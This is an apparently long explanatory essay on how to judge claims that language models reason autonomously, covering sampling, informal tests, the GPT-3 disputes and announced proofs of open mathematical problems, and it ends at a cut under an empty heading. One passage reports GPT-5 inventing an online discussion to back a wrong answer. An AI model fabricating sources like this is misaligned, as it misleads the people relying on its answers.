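# Evaluating claims that language models reason autonomously

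## What it means to say a language model reasons on its own

A language model is a computer program that continues text, trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Since about 2022, researchers and companies have claimed that these models can reason, and that they can do so autonomously, with no person steering them towards the answer. Other researchers deny this. The evidence ranges from a few of a user's prompts to refereed trials on unpublished mathematics, and much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different claims.

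### Models, runs, harnesses and verifiers

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, and appends it to the text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero the program should always pick the most likely token, and above zero it can pick others. Some variation remains even at zero because, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, the computing system adds randomness of its own. Each token affects the choice of the next, so one different pick early on can change the rest of the answer. The same model may therefore get a problem right in one run (a complete pass through a problem or test) and wrong in another.

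A reasoning model is a language model with additional training on problems. In the training that *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes, the model receives a question, generates a sequence of intermediate tokens, often called a chain of thought, and then answers. The extra text improves performance significantly. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats this text as a kind of working memory, because the model's computation starts afresh at every token and the text so far carries the process forward. Even so, the text, read as English, may not be a true account of how the model got its answer.

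Most of the systems in the news combine a model with a harness, which is software that splits up the work, calls the model repeatedly and checks its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting loop of reasoning, acting and observing as running without a person guiding it by hand. A harness can change both the results and the cost. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems on unpublished research mathematics, gave the same ten problems to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and to ProofCouncil, a harness that calls Astra and several other models. Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888.

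A verifier is a program or procedure, separate from the model, that checks whether an answer is correct. In mathematics it is often Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A verifier may check only the final answer, or it may be part of the harness and reject attempts until one passes. If the verifier is a program, its rejections don't count as human help, however many there are.

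### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a language model "reasons autonomously" can mean that it gets right answers without human help, that it gets them by reasoning rather than recall, or that it gets them reliably. Strict autonomy means that nobody gives the model a hint, corrects its mistakes or chooses between its attempts after handing it the problem. Reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that would also work on new problems of the same kind, while recall means reproducing or lightly adapting an answer or method from training. Reliability is how consistently the model succeeds on repeated tasks of the same kind.

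An old puzzle shows how these differ, using three hypothetical models. The puzzle asks how many squares, of any size, are on a chessboard. The answer is 204: 64 of the smallest size, 49 of the next size up, and so on to the single square that covers the whole board.

Model A gets no help, but the puzzle was in its training text. It reproduces 204 in three runs out of ten and answers 64 in the others. Its successes are autonomous, but they are unreliable and involve no reasoning. Model B answers 64 until the user asks about the bigger squares. It then counts the squares of each size and adds them up, a method that would also give the right answer, 285, for a nine-by-nine board. This is reasoning, but it needs help and is unreliable, because the model makes an addition error more often than not. Model C needs the same hint and then reproduces 204 every time. It also answers 204 for a nine-by-nine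 board, so it is reliable only on the original question.

Actual cases divide in much the same way. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, can't have been copied, since no proof existed. But the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who found it with Anthropic's model Claude, describes guiding the search, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave open Erdős problems to a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with no human guidance, and it proved one conjecture about graphs in one attempt out of three.

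The reasoning claim is the hardest to test, because a right answer looks the same however the model reached it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a search. The system starts from a problem x, moves through intermediate states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and halts at the first state sₖ that passes a stopping test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. This differs from a fixed routine with several steps because both the choice of each step and the number of steps depend on what the system has found so far.

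On this view, a reasoning test measures something weaker when it is contaminated, meaning that the model was trained on the test problems or close relatives of them, or can look them up. In Nwadike and colleagues' example, a model that has seen three school mathematics questions may still have to work out the fourth, whereas a model that has seen 10,000 can complete a familiar pattern. Final answers don't distinguish the two, so Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to also check whether the steps in the intermediate text are valid and whether the text faithfully reflects the process behind the answer.

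That remedy faces a serious objection. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, collects evidence against reading the intermediate tokens as thinking. If the objection holds even partly, a persuasive transcript is weak evidence. A safer test is to change the problem and see whether the model still succeeds.

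An average score doesn't show how consistently a system performs on each task. Suppose one system solves the same seven tasks out of ten in every run, and another solves each of the ten tasks in seven runs out of ten. Both score 70%. A user can plan around the first system's failures, but has to check all of the second system's work because it could fail on any task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

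### Kambhampati's question

Sceptics developed their case when models were far weaker than today's. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) discussed GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and objected that in the summer of 2022 most claims that language models could reason were "still somewhat anecdotal". Kambhampati's group responded by testing models on planning problems. GPT-4 did modestly, and far worse once the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions.

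Kambhampati distinguished "principled reasoning" from giving correct answers "from memory and pattern finding". In this account, language models perform approximate retrieval. They rebuild a likely completion word by word from what they have absorbed, whereas a database returns the exact record it holds. The model's output can be new and correct even if the model didn't derive it. Kambhampati didn't dismiss pattern finding, which is a large part of how people solve mathematical problems too. But by this standard, a hunch counts as reasoning only if the system can also establish from first principles that it is correct.

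Kambhampati gives the example of the job-interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first time an interviewer asked it, the answer may have revealed something about the candidate's analytical skill. Now it mostly reveals whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. The training data of a model trained on the web includes many such lists.

Kambhampati advised letting the model generate candidate answers and having an external verifier accept or reject them. He distrusted the common alternative, in which a person prompts the model repeatedly, because someone who knows the answer can steer the model without meaning to. The owner of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, steered the horse in the same way.

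Kambhampati argued that nothing in the training of language models would suggest they could do principled reasoning. This was reasonable for programs that had mainly learned to predict text, but the argument doesn't apply to reasoning models, which also train on problems with the help of verifiers, as his group's 2025 paper describes. Tests still need to distinguish deriving an answer from retrieving it, and this gets harder as the training data grows.

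We can learn little about current systems from the old test results. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's October release contained full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems. Performance is still uneven, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

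Someone who holds the 2024 view could reply that the models still only guess and that the proof checkers certify the results. This objection has some merit when a harness lets a model keep trying until Lean accepts a proof, but it fits First Proof's trial of GPT-6 Astra poorly. In that trial, the model had one attempt at each problem and no human input, and the referees saw its proofs only after the run was over. Seven of the ten were correct.

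### Tao's template

A yes-or-no answer to "Can models do research mathematics?" would not be much use. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay that grew out of a July 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) suggested a more exact template for such claims, in which each "some" is a blank to fill in: in the near future, some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality.

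Each "some" is a blank, and the claim depends on how the blanks are filled. Tao writes that mathematicians could largely carry on as before if even the weak versions were false, but will find that very hard if the strongest are true. He doesn't try to settle which versions are true, and observes that most of the public evidence leaves out figures needed to fill the blanks.

In autumn 2026, an enthusiast might say that GPT-6 Astra "can do research mathematics", thinking of First Proof's October trial, and a sceptic might deny it, thinking of the Erdős problems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) sets out the trial's conditions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that Astra had web search and that a proof passed if its correctness score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that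 this threshold allows minor errors that are easy to correct.

| Blank | The enthusiast, citing First Proof | The sceptic, citing Adamczewski and Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | GPT-6 Astra with web search, one attempt per problem | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra in a fixed harness, with Lean and an offline library of papers, one attempt per problem |
| Expense | $36 for all ten problems | Up to $300 and 72 hours for each problem |
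| Human supervision | None during the run | None during the run |
| Tasks | Ten problems with unpublished human proofs of at most 12 pages | 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that Bloom picked for interest and difficulty |
| Fields | A range from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics | Erdős's favourites, chiefly number theory and combinatorics |
| Success rate | 7 of 10 | 2 of 68 |
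| Correctness and quality | A passing score from expert referees; adequate citations in only 4 of 10 | A complete proof that Lean accepts, with no credit for clear writing |

Both of them are right. The enthusiast can accept every entry in the sceptic's column, and the sceptic every entry in the enthusiast's, without either giving anything up. They would disagree about capability only if they filled in all the blanks alike and still expected different success rates. (They might also disagree about which tasks deserve the name of research mathematics, but no further test of the model will settle that.)

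Changing one or two blanks can change the result substantially. Adamczewski and Bloom made further, less systematic attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and some different configurations, and the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The blank for tools needs particular care because "AI systems" can mean one system or the best of several. Each of First Proof's ten problems was solved by at least one system, but no single system solved more than nine. The date also matters, because all 68 conjectures were open in August, but people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

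Tao's blanks only partly match the three claims. The blank for human supervision covers autonomy. The blank for success rate covers only part of reliability, because a model that solves seven of ten problems with one attempt at each might not solve the same seven again. No blank covers recall, although Tao lists contamination among the things that often go undisclosed. Choosing open problems prevents a model from copying a finished solution, but doesn't show how far the model has adapted known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas and techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of earlier work.

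## What a few informal trials can show

Most opinions about language models rest on anecdotal tests, meaning a few informal trials that the tester chooses, with no fixed plan for counting the results. For example, someone types in a riddle, gets a brilliant or an absurd answer, and posts a screenshot. A test like this can settle some claims, but it can rarely supply the success rate in Tao's template, which is often what people are arguing about.

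### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is that a system can do something at least once. One success proves it, provided that someone has checked the answer and ruled out luck and outside help. A universal claim is that the system always succeeds, or never does, and one counterexample refutes it. A rate claim is about how often the system succeeds on some class of tasks. A single trial is almost no evidence for a rate claim, because a screenshot of one success could come from a model that solves one problem in 1,000 or from one that solves 999.

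More trials help, but slowly. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of some class of tasks, and that a tester draws n of them at random. The chance that the model gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does get them all right, the tester can rule out any value of p that would have made this less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still in play, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound:

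p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten right answers out of ten are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about a quarter, and by the same calculation, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success rate of 26%.

All this assumes that the tasks are a random sample of those the claim covers, which is almost never true of an anecdotal test. If a claim covers 100 kinds of puzzle, and the model always solves ten kinds and always fails the other 90, a tester who picks a kind at random for each trial has one chance in ten billion of seeing ten successes in a row. But a tester who happens to choose only from the ten solvable kinds will always see ten successes, and the formula will give an upper bound of 26% on a failure rate that is really 90%. Running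 300 trials this way would make the error worse, because the bound would shrink to 1%.

Choosing which results to publish has a similar effect. People who get a perfect score are the most likely to post about it. If 20 people each try ten random tasks on a model that fails 26% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

### The dispute over GPT-3

In August 2020, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University criticized it in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Most of their prompts were the openings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 sent a lawyer with a stained suit to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3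 learns correlations between words "and nothing more".

Marcus and Davis (2020) tested GPT-3's commonsense reasoning, but OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. Their article mainly showed failures, but *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 results: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt the game handled well and kept no record of those.

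In *GPT-3*, a long web page of experiments with the model, Gwern Branwen objected to testing GPT-3 through AI Dungeon. The game's makers had trained their version further on adventure stories and changed how it selected words, so it was a poor stand-in for GPT-3. When Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the prompts that the game had failed, it handled about half of them. Gwern also thought that testers caused many of GPT-3's apparent failures. A few lines of text without context could belong to any genre, and even a person might not know whether to continue them with a joke or an answer. Random sampling could also produce a wrong answer when the model was able to give a right one. Gwern concluded that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", and that the question is whether any prompt works.

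A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that some critics had set the temperature to zero. At that setting, if the most likely tokens lead to a wrong answer, the model will give the same wrong answer every time, so ten such failures amount to one trial. Another setting might almost always give the right answer.

Marcus and Davis anticipated the rewording objection. They reported that GPT-3 got the grape juice right if the prompt first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offered "dangerous" and "safe" as options. They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it doesn't refute the claim that GPT-3 sometimes has the knowledge. The reworded success is weak evidence for that claim, though, because guessing between two options is right half the time, and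 guessing independently on five wordings gives a 97% chance of at least one right answer. Gwern's rule holds only if the tester has ruled out guessing, which we can't judge without knowing how many prompts the tester tried.

A list of failures could not establish the article's broadest claim, that GPT-3 never infers anything about the world. It could show only that GPT-3 does not always do so, and the 71 successes still needed an explanation.

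Favorable claims about GPT-3 could be just as weak. Admirers had shown that GPT-3 would answer "yo be real" to nonsense questions if the prompt told it to. Davis tried this with a modified prompt and reported every example he ran. GPT-3 sometimes answered "yo be real" to meaningful questions too, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

### What became of the failures

By 2022 OpenAI had released a newer GPT-3. Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, pointed out that updates had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Alexander tried six of the 2020 failures on the new version, which got four right and one wrong, with one doubtful. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran 80 prompts, including the ones that GPT-3 had got right. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%, but some answers got worse. Asked how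 many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in the rerun.

Retesting old failures can detect only improvement, and it can show improvement where there is none. If an unchanged model had an even chance of success on each prompt, rerunning six past failures would produce three successes on average, and four or more about a third of the time.

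OpenAI might also have patched the famous examples. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes questions about absurd correlations, such as one between Donald Trump's tweets and the price of corn. GPT-3 had once answered them with nonsense, but now gave the same sensible sentence every time. A year later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered 15 out of 15 of the old problems correctly. Some commenters suspected that the prompts were in its training data. Others replied that the published discussions contained mostly GPT-3's wrong answers, and one commenter who reworded a couple of the prompts found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is some evidence against patching, but a test of two reworded prompts is still anecdotal.

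Marcus argued in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the important question was whether the general weakness persisted, regardless of whether the specific prompts still failed. He offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He may well have been right, but such a bet would be very easy to win, even if the model rarely failed. Someone who tries 300 random prompts on a model that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and testers who look for weak spots will do better. Finding many failures in a day would show that the model can fail, but to judge how easily it fails, we would also need to know how many prompts Marcus and Davis tried.

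### Sparks of AGI

Enthusiasts also collected informal trials, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which tested an early version of GPT-4. Most of its authors worked at Microsoft, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls it one of the most controversial papers of its year. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the team, explained the method in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). The team had set standard benchmarks aside, partly because they were too easy for GPT-4 and partly because they might have been in its training data. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench tests to reveal such leaks, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck preferred to ask difficult, creative questions whose answers he didn't expect to be online.

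Bubeck's favourite test was asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in mathematical documents. GPT-4 produced a crude but recognisable one. Eisenstein reports in *A test of artificial intelligence* that the researchers then heavily altered the drawing's code, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore it. GPT-4 identified the head and put a horn on it, which Bubeck called "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening". The second test is much better than the first, because a unicorn from the training data would have been little help with code that the researchers had just altered. Still, it supports only the claim that GPT-4 could make such a repair once, and doesn't show how often it could do so.

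PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate* quotes Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who accused Microsoft of dressing up publicity as research. But he also noted that the authors acknowledge in the paper's introduction that their approach is "subjective and informal" and may fall short of scientific standards. Bubeck volunteered that GPT-4 made elementary addition mistakes and couldn't work out which digit of a sum to change to get a given result. He also said that GPT-4 hadn't proved new theorems, though later models have.

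A more serious problem was that outsiders could not repeat the experiments. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Eisenstein that it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested. According to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, so an outsider's failure to get the same result proved little. Marcus added that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments. If so, even an original question might be in the training data by the time someone asked it again.

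Five months after *Sparks*, *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion. Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 varied problems, analysed its answers closely, and judged the model "utterly incapable of reasoning". Even if the problems had been a random sample and GPT-4 had failed all 21, its true success rate could have been as high as 13%. His analysis shows how GPT-4 went wrong on those problems, but it can't establish that the model was utterly incapable of reasoning.

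### Strawberries and car washes

Researchers have since followed up two viral failures properly. The first is that in 2024 most models answered two when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives the usual explanation that a model receives numbers standing for tokens instead of the letters themselves. It also reports that the ChatGPT models of the time answered three if the user first asked for a list of the letters and then for a count.

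*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes a letter-counting test on 500 randomly sampled words. Random sampling makes the resulting error rate meaningful. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reports that models could recognise which letters a word contained but not count them, so the usual explanation is incomplete at best. Word frequency made little difference. Errors rose with the number of repeated letters, and most models couldn't count correctly when a letter appeared more than twice. "Strawberry" has three r's, so it was an unusually hard case. The screenshots showed a real weakness, but anyone who took them as typical would have overestimated how often models miscount.

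The models' later success needs the same caution. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) acknowledges that the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly by November 2025, but slight variations, such as an extra r in the word, could still cause errors. Its appendix offers evidence that developers had trained models on the question itself. The appendix also says that the variations were selected from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they show that failures remained but not how common they were.

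The second case dates from early 2026. Users told chatbots they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 or 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Many chatbots recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes sceptics who took this as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

Different testers reported different failure rates. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reported that every major model tested said to walk. *The Carwash Test*, a trial of nine systems by the blogger chorrocks, found that roughly half failed. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by Opper, a company that sells access to models, found that 42 of the 53 said to walk on a single run. Of the 11 that answered correctly, only five did so consistently over ten runs. Opper also put the question to 10,000 people,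 and 71.5% of them chose to drive. Most of the models did worse than that, but many people also answered incorrectly.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) followed up the anecdote with a controlled test, comparing the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word, before they could write out any steps. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability on all six wordings of the question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" the higher probability on all six, which is enough to refute the claim that language models can't get this right. Removing the distance from the question shifted every model towards "drive". This fits the diagnosis in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) that the models rely on the stated distance and overlook the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash.

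The prompt also made a large difference. Jo ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times under each of six conditions. With the bare question, it was never right. With instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time, and this rose to 95% when Jo also added details about the user and the car. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports 100 right answers out of 100 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with those instructions alone. By the formula above, that puts the failure rate below about 3%, but only for this question and this prompt. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 times out of 20 with the other.

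### The use of a hunch

Informal probing is still worthwhile because it takes only a few minutes and turns up behaviour that no benchmark designer had planned for. The 500-word counting test grew out of the strawberry question, and controlled studies followed the car wash joke within weeks. Kambhampati's group had similarly answered loose claims about GPT-3 with planning tests. Marcus and Davis warned researchers not to use their list as a benchmark, but hoped it would help someone build one. Marcus later wrote that such limited access could yield at best "a pretty good hunch".

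A hunch is more useful when the tester discloses how it came about. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis warns that his examples are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and that he left out about ten right answers to one of the stories, so readers know not to calculate a success rate from the list. Marcus and Davis also disclosed the AI Dungeon filter themselves, and their critics would have had much less basis for criticism if they hadn't.

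## Announced solutions to open mathematical problems

The most impressive evidence that models can reason on their own comes from announcements that a model has solved an open problem in mathematics. Most of these are curated demonstrations, meaning that someone chose the results from a larger set of attempts and left some or all of the others unreported. Marcus and Davis's list of GPT-3 failures was selected in a similar way. But a mathematical solution can come with a proof, which a competent reader can check without knowing how many earlier attempts failed.

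### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

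In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke describe the work behind the post. They gave GPT-5 every problem that the site listed as open, nearly 700, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the listing. The prompts contained no hints about particular problems. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. "Open" on the site meant roughly that at least one mathematician had looked for a published solution and not found one. As a graduate student, Sawhney had worked on such a problem before finding the solution in a paper called *On a problem of P. Erdős*. Sellke's post had accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open", but Weil's version changed this to "previously unsolved".

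Some of the criticism was wrong too. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But the prompts asked for existing solutions, and GPT-5 supplied the references. It also did a little mathematics. A version of Problem 750 concerns whether a network can need infinitely many colours to give linked points different colours, even though any m of its points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. GPT-5 found an older paper on a network of this kind, in which nearly all of any m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either. It then pointed out, unprompted, that the larger group meets the problem's requirement. Sawhney and Sellke call this an easy deduction, but a search engine couldn't have made it.

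*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* also contains a case that fits Olson's description much better. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many parity checks an error-correcting code needs to exclude certain patterns built from a network of n points. GPT-5 first insisted that the answer was about n and invented an online discussion to support it. When the researchers challenged this answer, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least n/2 parity checks, rounded down. The researchers then found a matching construction themselves. They soon learned that Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound.

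GPT-5 may have rediscovered the proof, but it more likely recalled it, because its argument is identical to the one in Alon's paper. Without that paper for comparison, the conversation would have looked like a good example of reasoning, since it has false starts, an objection and then a correct proof. GPT-5 Pro did find the paper in response to a fresh query.

The literature searches were also useful for testing whether a solution was new. Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed searches on the problem pages, and Sawhney and Sellke describe these as a "soft certificate" that no published solution is likely to exist.

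### Two results that were new

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has slightly fewer than 2n such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, the maximum would stay below n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero.

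Bloom had long criticized people for using his website to measure AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. By contrast, mathematicians had written numerous papers about the unit distance problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe its solution and those of two other famous Erdős problems as "a watershed moment".

The second result concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never flattens a small region, and it can be reversed near any point. The conjecture was that the whole map can then be reversed too, so no two points land in the same place.

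In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample on X. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from the post. The map sends three numbers (x, y, z) to three others:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first point is easy to check because every term containing x or y vanishes, leaving only z. The other two take a few minutes by hand. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and in all higher ones. It is true in one dimension and was still open in two.

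Checking the map is far easier than finding it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Tao's blog, points out that the determinant of a map like this could have more than a thousand non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel. A search that tried polynomials at random would almost certainly never find such a map, but that doesn't tell us who or what guided the search. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. This credit is consistent with almost any division of labour between people and model.

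### What a proof settles

Reporting only the best result usually weakens the evidence. If a company tests a model 20 times on a multiple-choice exam and publishes the best score, some of that score is luck. Selection doesn't weaken a proof in this way, because luck can help someone find a proof but doesn't affect whether it is correct. Even if Alpöge had discarded 10,000 wrong maps, this one would still send the three points to the same place.

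A checked proof supports an existence claim no matter how its author selected it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the unit distance result an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. Checking the proof establishes that it exists, but whether a model found it autonomously also depends on what people did, which the proof doesn't record.

Checking a solution can take much more work than it did for the Jacobian map. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to derive from first principles a deep theorem that the prose version could cite, because nobody had yet added that theorem to Lean's library.

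Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. When OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, a reader who trusted Lean had to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument, according to noze. But the answer to a problem can depend on how it is formalized. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on formal versions of Erdős problems. One of these, Problem 741, depends on the word "density", which has several definitions. The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

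### What the announcements leave out

Tao's template for claims about AI includes expense, supervision and success rate, details that announcements rarely provide. In the same essay, Tao complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help or the overlap with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom group these complaints into four shortcomings (reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human scaffolding and contamination) and add a fifth, the lack of comparison across models.

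Reporting bias does the most damage to claims about rates. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one success in 20 attempts. A system that succeeds 90% of the time is practically certain to have at least one. The announcement of a success is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely from the strong system as from the weak one, so someone who hears only that there was a success learns very little about which system produced it.

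Leaving out failures also makes the reported costs misleading. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents its August results as "a selection", each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had tried at that cost without success. If it tried 500 problems in total to get these ten results, each result could have cost up to $100,000.

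On human scaffolding, Adamczewski and Bloom observe that the people behind these projects are probably sophisticated mathematicians and haven't published their prompts, so their insight may have steered the search to an unknown degree. Contamination ranges from cases like the parity-check proof, where the whole argument was already in print, to cases where the model combines known techniques in a new way. Much respectable human research is also done in this second way.

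The fifth shortcoming is that these announcements don't let us compare models. OpenAI's unit distance result and Alpöge's Jacobian map came from different models working on different problems. We can't tell from either result whether the other company's model could have produced it, or whether an older model could have done so a year earlier if someone had asked.

In 2025 Tao and three colleagues reported all their results from trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and improves them over many generations. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. These figures give a success rate for AlphaEvolve used by four mathematicians who spent months learning how to prompt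 it, not for the system working alone. By contrast, Tao described what other people were publishing as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

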